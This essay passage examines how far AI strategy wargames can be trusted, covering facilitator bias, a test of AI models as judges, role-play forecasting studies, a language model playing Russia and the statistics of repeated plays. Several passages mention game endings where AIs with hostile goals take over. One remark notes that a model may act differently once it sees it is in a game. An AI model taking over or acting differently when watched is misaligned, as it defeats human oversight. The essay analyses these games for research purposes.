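Facilitators' beliefs can also affect how they interpret a game after it ends. Players often objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to take control of events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this objection under the heading of common misconceptions. They allow that it may be a realistic view of how markets work, but suggest that it may also show a blind spot, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent for such a company. Such disagreement is some of the most useful information a game can produce,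 because it can't have come from the facilitator. If facilitators count agreement as a finding and disagreement as a misconception, the game can only confirm what they already think.

### The same moves under different judges

Few people have measured how much the choice of adjudicator affects a game's results. Two facilitators who run the same game will see different moves from different players, so their games may end differently for reasons other than their rulings. Daniel Epstein, who runs a wargaming consultancy called the Long Game Project, avoids this problem in *Thumb on the scale* (October 2026) by having several judges rule on the same recorded moves and dice rolls. The moves come from nine plays of his company's exercise about the Hugging Face break-in, with 42 moves in each.

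Each move comes with a claimed chance of success and arguments for and against. The judge turns these into a target number and a bonus or penalty, and the move succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus the adjustment, reaches the target. In one case, the player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. Under the rulebook, the target is 9 and the roll gets a bonus of 2, so the move succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging without the rulebook, sets a target of 12 with no bonus or penalty, so the same roll fails.

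Epstein tried four ways of ruling: using the rulebook's number unchanged, having an AI judge adjust that number, having an AI judge set the number freely, and taking the median of four AI judges' free rulings. He also ran two of the judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5, a second time on the same moves.

| Judge | Outcomes that changed on a second run when it adjusted the rulebook | Outcomes that changed on a second run when it ruled freely |
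|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A judge who starts from a fixed number would predictably be more consistent, but the size of the difference is new information. In Intelligence Rising, four teams with two policy actions each need eight rulings a turn, or 40 to 56 over a typical play. If human facilitators varied as much as these free-ruling judges, between five and nine of those rulings would come out differently when the same facilitator ruled on the same moves again.

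Most of this did not show in the total scores. The panel of four reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successful moves rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only whether the facilitator was generous or harsh on average would notice almost no difference, even though different players were winning.

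Epstein then asked whether the changes affected the exercise's four published findings. He counted how many rulings each finding depended on and in how many of the nine plays it still appeared under other judges.

| Finding | Rulings it rested on | Plays with the finding under the rulebook | Range across the AI judges, including second runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
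| The laboratory opens a secret phase of the incident to investigators | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators admit that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about the next generation of agents depended on one move succeeding, and its count changed for every judge that Epstein ran a second time. He suggests that a finding resting on few rulings is easier to overturn, but offers this as a hypothesis because he has only four findings. The four don't fit it perfectly, since the one with 11 rulings moved less than the one with 15.

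Having many rulings also doesn't protect against circularity. Random errors tend to cancel over 190 rulings, but a facilitator's settled belief pushes all 190 in the same direction. Epstein notes that a finding based on many rulings can still be overturned if the changes to those rulings go in one direction and the result is close to a threshold. A facilitator who consistently favours companies over regulators could produce a very stable finding that regulators fail.

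The second runs measure inconsistency rather than belief, because a facilitator with a fixed opinion would give the same rulings every time. Replacing one judge with another comes closer to testing for belief, and it changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than rerunning the same judge would have. Nine plays are too few to be confident of even that difference. The AI judges were also similarly generous on average, allowing between 66% and 76% of moves to succeed, a much narrower range than the 80% and 20% of the invented facilitators.

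This is some reason to think judges differ less than the worked example supposes, but AI models learn from much of the same text and may share an outlook that human experts don't have. No human wargamers have yet ruled on the same moves. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 moves without seeing the AI judges' decisions.

The exercise has no correct answers, so Epstein can say how often rulings changed but not which were right. His judges knew less about the state of the game than a human umpire would. In a live game, a reversed result would change later moves, but these players were scripted, so the experiment probably understates how far two storylines would diverge. It also covers only one exercise, which Epstein's own company designed.

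### Remedies and what they leave in place

Fixed rules remove the facilitator's inconsistency, but they still reflect the beliefs of whoever wrote them. Epstein's rulebook shows how such a belief can go unnoticed. The scripted players claimed an average chance of success of about 59%, but the rulebook gave them about 74%. One reason is that each argument for a move in excess of the number against it added five percentage points to its chances, up to 15. In effect, the rule treats plans with more listed advantages as better.

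Good adjudication rules need data. Burns and colleagues report that instructors in the Naval War College's Halsey Alfa programme, which repeatedly games a war in the Pacific, build their adjudication tables from real operations, trials, exercises and intelligence assessments. Designers of AI strategy games have much less data on questions such as whether a president could seize a laboratory just before a breakthrough. A precise table would contain the same guesses a facilitator would make without one, but would look more reliable. Weuve and colleagues warn that game models steer play towards whatever they represent well, and that controllers who don't understand a model's limits may trust it too much.

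One clear advantage of fixed rules over a facilitator's private judgement is that anyone can read them before the game and object. If the extra check on American nationalisation appears in a published rulebook, a constitutional lawyer can say whether it is too strict.

Panels replace one person's beliefs with several people's. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the Center for Naval Analyses, defends this method in the proceedings that Burns and colleagues edited. He recommends open debate among experts for exploratory subjects, because nobody knows the numbers that a formal model would need. The experts share what they know, argue, and compromise on a plausible outcome, and he would trust that outcome more if there were more experts and they knew more. He rightly adds that people should believe the resulting story to the degree that they trust the experts who produced it.

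A compromise can also simply be the most senior person's view. To reduce the pressure to defer, Epstein's method, adapted from Mouat, has everyone estimate the odds separately and reveal them at the same moment. Small groups use the median, which stops one extreme estimate from skewing the result. The organisers also record how widely the estimates varied.

A panel of facilitators only helps if its members hold different beliefs. Three facilitators who all think sabotage works 80% of the time will produce an estimate of 80%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that existing facilitators recruited new ones through their professional networks, which limited diversity. Organisers would have to look for people who disagree with them, such as a sceptic about rapid AI progress or a specialist in Chinese politics.

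Recording disagreement may not show which rulings are unreliable. In Epstein's experiment, the AI panel departed from the rulebook on 9.1% of moves when its members nearly agreed and on 10.5% when they disagreed widely. Members could also answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Human panels may do better, but organisers shouldn't assume that a ruling is reliable because the panel nearly agreed on it.

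Rotating facilitators between plays is useful only if the organisers report each facilitator's results separately. If the generous and the sceptical facilitator each ran half the plays, sabotage would succeed in 45% of them, a figure that reflects neither person's view. Reporting their separate rates of 72% and 18% would show readers how much the result depended on the facilitator. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising acknowledge small differences in how they resolved attempts at nationalisation. Comparing how often those attempts succeeded under each facilitator would have shown how much the differences mattered.

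The easiest remedy is a log of each move the players attempted, the odds the facilitator gave it, the reason for those odds and the result. Weuve and colleagues describe undocumented "hand waving", in which a controller overrides or improvises a result without recording it, and analysts then misunderstand why the players did what they did next. The odds should be recorded as numbers, because words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. Mouat points out that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance.

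With such a log, readers can replace the facilitator's beliefs with their own. If players attempted sabotage in 90% of plays, a reader who thinks it would work 40% of the time can calculate that it should succeed in 36% of plays. This works well for a single move but less well for a whole storyline, because players would have made different choices after a different result. A facilitator's written reasons may also be as unreliable as a player's.

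Logging every ruling would be hard in the largest wargames. In one game at the Naval War College, adjudicators received an average of 683 orders per move, and a schedule of two moves a day leaves about two hours to adjudicate each move. An AI strategy game with eight policy actions per turn doesn't have this problem, and its organisers could log at least the few rulings that decided the ending.

Will Startin, who designs wargames that the Navy Warfare Development Command runs by email, accepts that the adjudicating team is a player and builds in checks on it. A lead adjudicator reviews whether each decision was fair and whether the team can explain it using assumptions and source documents. The team has two weeks for each move. A facilitator in a four-hour game has only minutes, but someone who wasn't in the room could review that game's decisive rulings the following week.

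### When the assumptions are the point

Some wargamers would reply that a game is supposed to bring out what experts believe. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for wargames at the Naval War College, says that an expert's judgement is also a set of rules, internal and built from personal experience. A game reveals those rules one ruling at a time. An expert can tell an interviewer that nationalising an American laboratory would be hard without explaining why, but a facilitator who rules on an attempt must decide who would resist, with what power and how successfully, and may discover an assumption that had never come up before.

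This is a good defence of playing the game, and it fits the modest aims that participants in the Naval War College's forum agreed on. They wanted adjudication to produce plausible outcomes that keep players planning, rather than predictions. Startin's team likewise wants players to see and discuss the assumptions behind a result.

This defence of citing the result holds only if the facilitator states the assumptions, which go unstated in many games, and the claim includes them, as in "if Congress resists nationalisation and Beijing's companies don't, China will find it easier to coordinate". Readers can then judge the claim as they would any other argument, regardless of how many times the game was played.

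Pellegrino also warns against trusting the experts' internal rules too much. Most officers' experience comes from peacetime, he says, and he doubts that anyone can tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea. Similarly, experts on AI and international politics base their assumptions about a government facing a rival's nearly finished system on experience of other crises. A ruling may seem natural to everyone in the room only because they have all read the same books.

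## Whether players choose as real leaders would

A facilitator's beliefs can shape every ruling, but the players choose their own moves, so their choices can add something the organisers didn't already believe. A player's decision to attack is evidence of what a president would do only if presidents would decide in a similar way. Forecasting researchers have tested this for ordinary conflicts, such as strikes and takeovers, by comparing role-players' decisions with those of the actual parties.

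### Role-plays of real conflicts

Around 1999, the New Zealand company Contact Energy wanted to know how its competitors would behave in a new wholesale electricity market. Its executives played the competitors' managers, but ignored the results because they were so different from what they expected of real managers. The company's general manager for electricity trading later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future". Kesten Green (2002) reports this one manager's recollection in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, before putting role play to a proper test.

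Green used six real conflicts, each between a few people with much at stake. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School in Philadelphia, had already used four of them. Green wrote up the other two, an investment decision at British Steel and a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. Each description stopped before the outcome and came with a list of three to six possible decisions. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts and picked ones that participants were unlikely to recognise. Green then collected forecasts in three ways:

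- People with no special knowledge, mostly students, read a description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green calls this unaided judgement.
- Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same. Green emailed 558 of them, and 21 took part.
- Other participants, nearly all students, acted out the conflict. They took on a role, read the description and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

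The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for the game theorists and 28% for unaided judgement. Picking at random from the lists would have been right 27% of the time.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had said suited their methods, and dropped a case in which a company's board decides without meeting its opponents. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

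| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of clubs' revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker proposes selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
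| A steelmaker's managers decide whether to buy new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over water from the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than the game theorists, it would beat them in all eight only about once in 256 tries. The most common role-play decision was the right one in seven of the eight. Green had asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be, and their median guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%).

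These figures allow an estimate of a likelihood ratio, which nobody has made for an AI strategy game. If every option on a list starts out equally likely, the average option has a 28% chance of being right. If a role-play ends in that option, the chance rises to 62%, which implies a ratio of about 4. The ratio for a student's unaided guess is about 1.2. The ratio for role-play varies by conflict, from about 2 for the artists' protest and the takeover to about 18 for the Euphrates. The Euphrates estimate comes from only ten sessions.

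### Why acting out a conflict helps

The role-players' advantage did not come from knowing the roles. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a test in which 48 pairs of people were given the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked to predict the outcome from the decision-makers' point of view. Their predictions were almost the same as those of people who hadn't seen the roles. Armstrong's explanation is that a forecaster has to guess one side's offer, the other side's response and the response to that, whereas role-players go through the exchange.

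Playing a role also leads people to make decisions they would reject as individuals. In the case that Green later dropped, players acted as the board of a company that sold a drug called Panalba. Independent scientists had unanimously advised taking the drug off the market, and the US regulator wanted to do so. Armstrong's team ran the case with 83 groups in 12 countries. No group withdrew the drug, and 76% decided to keep selling it and fight the ban, as the real company had done. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, 2% chose that option.

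Something similar may have happened in Intelligence Rising, where no team delayed its final system over safety even though many players knew the risks well. The Panalba result suggests that players acting against their private opinions needn't be a fault in the game, since people in real companies may also do this. But while the Panalba players were responding to a description of an actual company's position, the Intelligence Rising teams were also responding to a rule that rewarded deployment.

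Role-players have also come closer than observers to matching how people behave under pressure. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants obeyed orders to give what they thought were electric shocks up to the maximum level. In a later role-play of the experiment, 80% of 30 players did so. Milgram asked 14 psychology students to predict the figure for his experiment, and they said 1%.

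### Objections to the experiments

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, accepts that researchers may pick past conflicts for their surprising endings, which would make observers look worse at predicting than they are. He checked this by comparing conflicts that observers found easy to predict with ones they found hard. Role-play cut the error by about half in both groups, and he saw no evidence of bias.

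This check only compares the chosen conflicts with one another, so it can't show whether they are typical. In three of the eight, the students' judgement was much less accurate than a random choice, which suggests that those endings were unusual. The gap in accuracy between role-play and judgement is therefore probably smaller for conflicts in general, though we can't infer from this whether role-play itself would be less accurate.

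The person who describes a conflict can also influence how a role-play ends. Someone who knows that a strike followed may unintentionally write more about the workers' grievances. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post on the debate, summarises a related argument by Bolton, one of Green's commentators, that designing a role-play already takes some knowledge of game theory. If so, part of the analysis happens before anyone starts playing. Green acknowledges that he and Armstrong compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended.

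The football dispute partly answers this objection, though it is only one conflict. Armstrong's team wrote the description from reports published in February 1982, before negotiations began. Six of the ten role-plays ended in a strike, while only 27% of the participants who gave an opinion expected one. Armstrong's forecast of a strike appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that July, and the players later struck for most of the regular season.

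The researchers also hoped that role-play would win, and they ran the sessions themselves. Armstrong replies that participants in experiments generally try to look good rather than to please the experimenter. But he wasn't a neutral judge, because he had developed the method. He also expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he got the editor's permission to tell Green that the journal would accept it if Green dealt reasonably with their concerns. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to commentators, Green (2002) called for people who favour game theory to repeat the research. That would be the best test, because they would hope for the opposite result.

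### From one decision to ten years

Green's players had to choose one of a few listed decisions. Players in Intelligence Rising can propose almost any policy, and they make decisions over ten years or more, each depending on what happened before. If a game has six turns, and on each turn the players have a 62% chance of deciding as real leaders would, the chance that they do so on all six is about 6%. Even 6% is too high, because Green's players chose from a list known to include something close to the real outcome.

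The lists of options also left out part of what happened in some conflicts. Green asked five people to rate each option's usefulness as a forecast from 0 to 10, with 10 for an exact match. In three of the eight conflicts, no option got a median rating of 10. Researchers drew up these lists with hindsight, so a list of possible responses to an unfamiliar technology will probably miss more.

The situations also differ. A nurse and a manager in a role-play both understand what a strike is and what a pay rise costs, and their opening situation really occurred. The opening situation in an AI strategy game is a forecast, and a player deciding whether to stop a rival's most advanced system has to imagine what that system would do. If the forecast situation never occurs, even a perfect portrayal of the president does not help predict what a president will do.

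Armstrong thinks role-play works best when two parties are in conflict, the changes at stake are large and little is known about similar cases. The arrival of advanced AI fits the last two conditions well. The first fits less well, since Intelligence Rising has four teams and the AI Futures exercise has up to 14 players. Role-play gave no advantage over polls in one contest with dozens of factions. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia held mock conventions, playing the delegates of a political party choosing its presidential candidate. They picked the right candidate 13 times out of 18, but in the 12 elections for which polls existed, the students and the polls were each right eight times.

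The experiments therefore give most support to the realism of players' choices in single exchanges within a play, such as an hour in which the American and Chinese teams negotiate over a pause. The Euphrates dispute is the closest to such an exchange among Green's conflicts. Iraq and Syria were massing troops on their border, Saudi Arabia had called a meeting, and Iraq was threatening to bomb a Syrian dam. In nine of the ten student groups, Syria ended up releasing more water, as it did in reality.

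That result also weakens the idea that players attack in AI strategy games simply because pretending to be a government makes people reckless. The students played two military dictatorships on the edge of war and nearly always settled. If trailing teams in Intelligence Rising often attack, the cause is more likely to be the situation, the rules for winning or the kind of people who play. However, the Euphrates players had a mediator and weren't playing for a score.

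### Who played Intelligence Rising

Most people who played the 43 sessions were already interested in advanced AI. In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or AI governance, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. In another 15, more than half were training to enter those fields, and in a further 14, at least a couple were working in or training for them. Half of the sessions that existing groups arranged were for university courses, training courses or student groups. The sessions at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60 participants each, while a normal session had 8 to 12.

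The plays were also concentrated in a few countries. Twenty-one were in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore, while eight were fully online. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the participants as socially clustered. Every play had a Chinese government team, so players from Europe and North America must often have had to guess how leaders in Beijing think.

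Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that the participants' expertise made the actions and stories more realistic. That is probably right for the company teams, since someone who works at an AI laboratory knows what its managers worry about. It is less convincing for the government teams, because the list of groups that arranged plays has no category for governments, though some officials may have played with a think tank or another group.

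The facilitators found that government players often struggled to come up with inventive regulation, and concluded that outside experts should advise governments early. But a real minister has a department that drafts regulations, while these players were two or three AI researchers with a few minutes per turn. Their lack of ideas may reflect who was playing.

The facilitators themselves have doubts about how well players portray leaders, noting that American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties. They also report that over the four years participants learned more about AI risk and portrayed actors more confidently. But players who have all read the same accounts of an AI race may portray a Chinese leader confidently and still all make the same mistakes.

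Green's students, by contrast, had no opinions about the disguised steel company, so his results can't show how accurate role-play is when players already have firm expectations about how events unfold.

The instructions players receive can also matter. Armstrong cites a 1984 study that found substantially different outcomes when people acted as they themselves would in a role than when they acted as they thought the real person would. He suggests running some sessions each way and trusting the results less if they differ. An AI researcher playing the president might pause development when acting as herself, which is evidence about AI researchers. If she instead imitates the president she reads about, she might refuse to pause, which is evidence about what AI researchers think of the president.

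### Experts and stand-ins

There is only weak evidence that recruiting players who have held the jobs they portray improves accuracy. Armstrong cites a 1977 review of political role-playing that concluded experts and novices produced similar results, and a 1980 comparison that found considerable similarities between the decisions of students and other people. He advises using people similar to the real parties if this costs little, and somewhat similar people otherwise.

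Green's experiments include a small direct test. Ten of the people who played the nurses' dispute had relevant experience as union negotiators, managers or professional mediators. They played in two groups, and neither had reached an agreement when Green stopped them after an hour and a half. When asked what would have happened, both groups chose the real decision. Sixteen of the 20 student groups had reached that decision. Two groups are far too few to show a difference in accuracy, but the professionals bargained for longer than the students, who typically took 45 minutes to an hour.

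In another test, Green gave the chairman's role in the steel company to students who described themselves as natural leaders, and the financial roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of these eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups with random casting. Expertise made little difference to forecasts from outside a conflict, either. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, about a third of forecasts by experts who used no formal method were correct, compared with 45% for forecasters who worked systematically from similar past conflicts.

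In a commentary, Wright offers a hypothesis about why stand-ins do so well. Nearly everyone has argued over money, been treated unfairly or had to decide whether to give in. Acting out a strike makes it obvious to a student how these experiences apply, while reading about one doesn't. If he is right, students can stand in for union leaders because the students have been in small versions of the same situation.

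This explanation is less encouraging for AI strategy games, because nobody, including a former president, has faced a smaller version of the situation in the last turn of an AI race game. An earlier review, which Wright cites, found good expert judgement in only six of 20 studies, in fields such as weather forecasting and bridge. It concluded that experts do well when the task falls within their professional experience and that experience lets them learn good judgement.

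Officials still have useful knowledge that students lack, such as who has to sign an order and which ally would object. Having officials play should therefore make a game more accurate about what a government can do, even if it doesn't better predict what the government will choose. The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which senior officials played ministers, have this advantage.

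### A language model as the adversary

Organisers who can't recruit Russian or Chinese officials have begun to give those roles to language models. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine*, found that simulated players behave differently from national security experts in the same crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that instead tested whether a model could pass as one particular government. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries.

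The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in waters near Svalbard where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The NATO players had to decide each response by majority. The model received the same incomplete information as the players. Its instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the most on Putin's regime, and required it to count the risks of escalation against each option. It had to produce a single national decision every turn. A supervisor checked its moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

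Afterwards, the attachés and four Russia specialists who had not played judged the model's behaviour and found much of it recognisable. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned crude oil exports from the Arctic and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This divided the NATO players. Some wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument.

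The specialists also thought the model's Russia was too reasonable. It never made nuclear threats, provoked anyone for effect or reacted disproportionately. One specialist described Russia's usual approach as a repeated game of chicken, which was largely missing from the model's play. Its government also carried out orders without delays, corruption or misunderstandings. The model made factual mistakes too, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

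Wolfe traces the caution to two likely causes, the penalty for escalation in the instructions and the model's tendency to give sensible, consensus-style answers. The first would mean that the outcome again reflects the designers' choices. The second may change with newer models, since ChatGPT 4.0 was far from the strongest system available even in 2025. A single game can't separate the two causes, but running the same crisis without the penalty would show how much of the restraint came from the instructions.

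### What a judgement of plausibility adds

Unlike the players, the four specialists had not spent hours inside the story, so living through it could not make the moves seem more natural to them. They also knew the record of the government that the model was imitating. They considered the model's Russia too cautious, and a reader can correct for that. If it holds back from a nuclear threat, that is little reason to think that the real government would, but if it cuts off energy exports, the same move by the real government is easier to believe.

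Approval from such specialists is weaker evidence than their objections. Suppose they would accept as plausible 90% of the moves a government would make and 60% of the moves it would not make, because many wrong moves still sound reasonable. Their approval then raises the odds that a move is right by a factor of only 1.5 (90% to 60%), while their objection lowers the odds by a factor of four (40% to 10%). These percentages are invented, but the pattern will hold whenever it is easier to come up with a believable move than the correct one.

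Specialists can also reject something that turns out to be true. Contact Energy's executives knew their industry but dismissed the outcome of their own role-play. Students predicted in only 15% of their forecasts, and game theorists in 23% of theirs, that the supermarket chain would accept the appliance maker's plan, which it did. Armstrong once negotiated with a publisher over a journal's royalties and, like most people whose opinion he asked, was confident of a deal. The talks failed, as they did in 42% of the role-plays he ran too late to use. A panel that filtered out surprising moves would have removed some of the most informative results in these experiments.

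Wolfe's report contains no numerical ratings, and the judges sometimes agreed and sometimes raised very different concerns. Green's five raters, who had the easier job of comparing options with a known outcome, agreed only modestly. A better test would disguise the cases, as Green did. Organisers could mix the moves from a game with moves that the same government made in little-known past crises, change the names, and ask specialists to pick out the real ones. If the specialists couldn't, that would be stronger evidence of realistic choices than a judgement that the player's moves sound plausible.

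That test needs a past record. Russia has one, but the chief executive of a company that has just built a system more capable than its whole staff does not. Wolfe acknowledges that validating an AI adversary's behaviour is difficult even when the adversary is Russia. Specialists judging the moves of someone playing such a chief executive can compare them only with their own expectations. Their agreement would be evidence that informed people find the storyline credible, but only weak evidence of how probable it is.

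### People playing an AI with random goals

No player resembles a superintelligent system, and nobody can compare a portrayal with a real one. Some organisers leave the hardest part of the role to chance. In the game Steven Adler described, dice determined his AI character's values.

The random draw replaces the player's opinion about whether the AI is dangerous with that of the organisers, who write the list of goals. If four of the six faces of a die give the AI goals that conflict with its makers' wishes, about two-thirds of the AIs will be hostile, whatever is true of real systems. If the organisers publish the list, readers can substitute their own odds.

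The draw also gives the other players a realistic problem, because they have to decide how far to trust a system whose aims they can't see. They can't infer those aims from what they know of the person playing it, such as whether that person worries about AI. Their responses are human behaviour, so they may be better evidence than the AI's own moves. If governments handed over power as readily to AIs with hostile goals as to AIs with friendly ones, that would show that these players couldn't tell them apart when the AI could lie only as well as a person can.

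The person playing the AI remains a poor guide to what a real AI would do. Someone told to value survival will interpret that as a human would, may borrow a personality from films, and may avoid winning early so as not to spoil the game for the other players. Armstrong's evidence that roles change people's choices doesn't apply to the AI player, because his players took roles that people had actually held.

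A language model playing this part would bring its own trained habits, though it might seem a more natural choice than a person because it is an AI system. Instructing it to pursue a randomly drawn goal would not change its underlying goals, and it may act differently once it recognises that it is in a game. Giving the same drawn goal to a person and a model would show where their plans differ, and the moves both found would be those that depend least on who was playing.

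## What one play shows and what more plays add

Even if players chose exactly as real leaders would, one play would give only one of the storylines those leaders might produce. The same players could have reached a different ending if the dice had rolled differently or one of them had negotiated more boldly. How much a result shows therefore depends partly on how many plays there were and how much they had in common.

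### Two plays with opposite endings

The humans easily won one version of the AI Futures exercise, and the AIs won the other. A participant who described both versions in 2026 attributed the difference to the two governments' bargaining positions. When the United States proposed the pause, it could expect to win the race if talks failed, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. China could not get trading partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not care about the risk.

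A single play can refute a claim that nobody would do something. In the second game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This refuted any claim that no informed player would go that far, or that the other players would refuse to believe it. The players also found the sequence of events coherent enough to continue.

One step on that path led to an observation that doesn't depend on the game. After the strikes, Taiwan, the largest source of new AI chips, mattered more. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds three a month, a month's output is 3% of the total. If strikes destroy 80 units, the same output is 15% of what remains.

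A single play gives almost no information about how often an event occurs. Suppose that strikes on data centres occur in some fixed share of all the plays that this game could produce. After one play with a strike, the 95% confidence interval for that share (the values that the result doesn't rule out by the usual standard) runs from 2.5% to 100%. At 2.5%, one play in 40 would contain a strike, and the observed play could be that one. If a second play had no strike, the interval would run from 1.3% to 98.7%.

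Comparing one play of each version is only slightly better. Suppose it makes no difference which country leads the pause, and the humans win half of all plays. Two plays would then end as these did 25% of the time. If the humans instead win 90% of plays when the United States leads and 10% when China does, two plays would end this way 81% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 3.2, enough to raise belief in the second hypothesis from 20% to 45%. The real ratio must be lower, because the calculation assumes that nothing else differed between the plays, but the AI's goals were drawn at random.

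Other people who discussed the account raised two objections. One came from another participant, who thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early, and wanted to try again. The scenario begins only about nine months before superintelligence, so a slow start is a big disadvantage. Replaying the same version with different people on the Chinese team would test this objection. If a bolder China won half the time, the first result would mostly reflect one team's caution.

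The second objection was about the rules. A commenter expected the future to contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because much of what an AI pursues comes from the instructions that each user or company gives it. The exercise had only a few AI factions that mattered. The reply was that the organisers had tried to represent this, but in their game the five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Smaller AIs could cause trouble and issue warnings without having much power. Settling this disagreement would require a variant with many more factions, which the commenter was invited to write. Replaying the same version a hundred times would not settle it, because every replay would have the same few factions.

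Even the first kind of test takes many plays. If the humans' true win rate were 60% under one version and 30% under the other, organisers would need about 40 plays of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 8 to 14 players and four hours per play, those 80 plays would take between 2,600 and 4,500 player-hours. The AI Futures Project has run a little over 30 plays in total.

### Forty-three plays that may count as nine

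Intelligence Rising has had more plays, and its starkest result is an event that never happened. No team in 43 plays delayed its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns. If each play has the same chance *p* of containing such a delay, and the plays are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in *n* plays is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 6.7%, the chance of 43 plays without a delay is 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. So we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 7%. Dividing three by the number of plays gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

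The plays weren't independent, however. Three people ran them all, and a facilitator who makes delay look harmful will tend to do so every time. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between facilitators. It is 0 if the choice of facilitator makes no difference and 1 if each facilitator gets the same outcome every time, in which case three facilitators provide only three observations, however many plays they run.

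With *m* plays per facilitator and a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent plays that would be equally informative is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Three facilitators sharing 43 plays equally would have about 14.3 each. If the correlation is 0.3, the divisor is 5, so the 43 plays count as about 9 independent plays and the upper bound rises to about 29%.

| Assumed correlation | Independent plays that 43 are worth | Upper bound on the rate of an event never seen |
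|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 41% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for an AI strategy game. The formula is only a rough guide when an event has never occurred, and the facilitators did not divide the plays equally, since some plays had more than one facilitator. The calculation also leaves out the players' overlapping social circles, which would reduce the effective number of plays further.

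Running more plays with the same three facilitators hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.3, 300 plays would count as just under 10 independent plays, and the bound would fall only from 29% to 26%. No number of plays could count as more than 10. If ten facilitators shared 43 plays, the plays would count as about 22 and the bound would fall to 13%. An organiser with a fixed budget should therefore train new facilitators before adding plays under the existing ones.

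Clustering also makes estimates less precise for events that do happen. Suppose a trailing team attacks in half of the 43 plays. If the plays are independent, the 95% interval is about 35% to 65%. If they count as only nine independent plays, it is about 17% to 83%, so attacks could be either rare or normal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that such attacks happen in "quite a few games", and the data might not support a much more precise phrase.

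More plays help reveal rare events. A storyline that occurs in 5% of plays has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in 43 independent plays. After 1,000 plays, even a storyline that occurs in one of every 200 is almost certain to have appeared. Someone who hears only that "in one of our games, the AI took over" can't tell whether that was one game of two or one of a thousand, so anyone who cites such a play should give the total.

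### What the average approaches

With more plays, the share that end in an attack approaches the rate that these rules, facilitators and kinds of player produce, which may differ from the real-world rate.

Suppose the real chance of an attack is 15%, but the game's rules reward attacks, so they occur in 40% of plays. Ten plays would typically include four attacks, giving a 95% interval from 12% to 74%. That range is too wide to be useful, but it includes the real chance of 15%. A thousand plays would typically include 400 attacks, with an interval from 37% to 43%. The organisers would now have a precise estimate of how often attacks occur in their game. If they read it as a forecast of real attacks, they would be more confident than they were after ten plays, even though the interval no longer includes 15%.

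Playing the game repeatedly reduces the effect of luck but not of bias. It is most useful when the organisers want to learn about the game itself, such as whether an ending was a fluke or whether changing one rule changes the endings.

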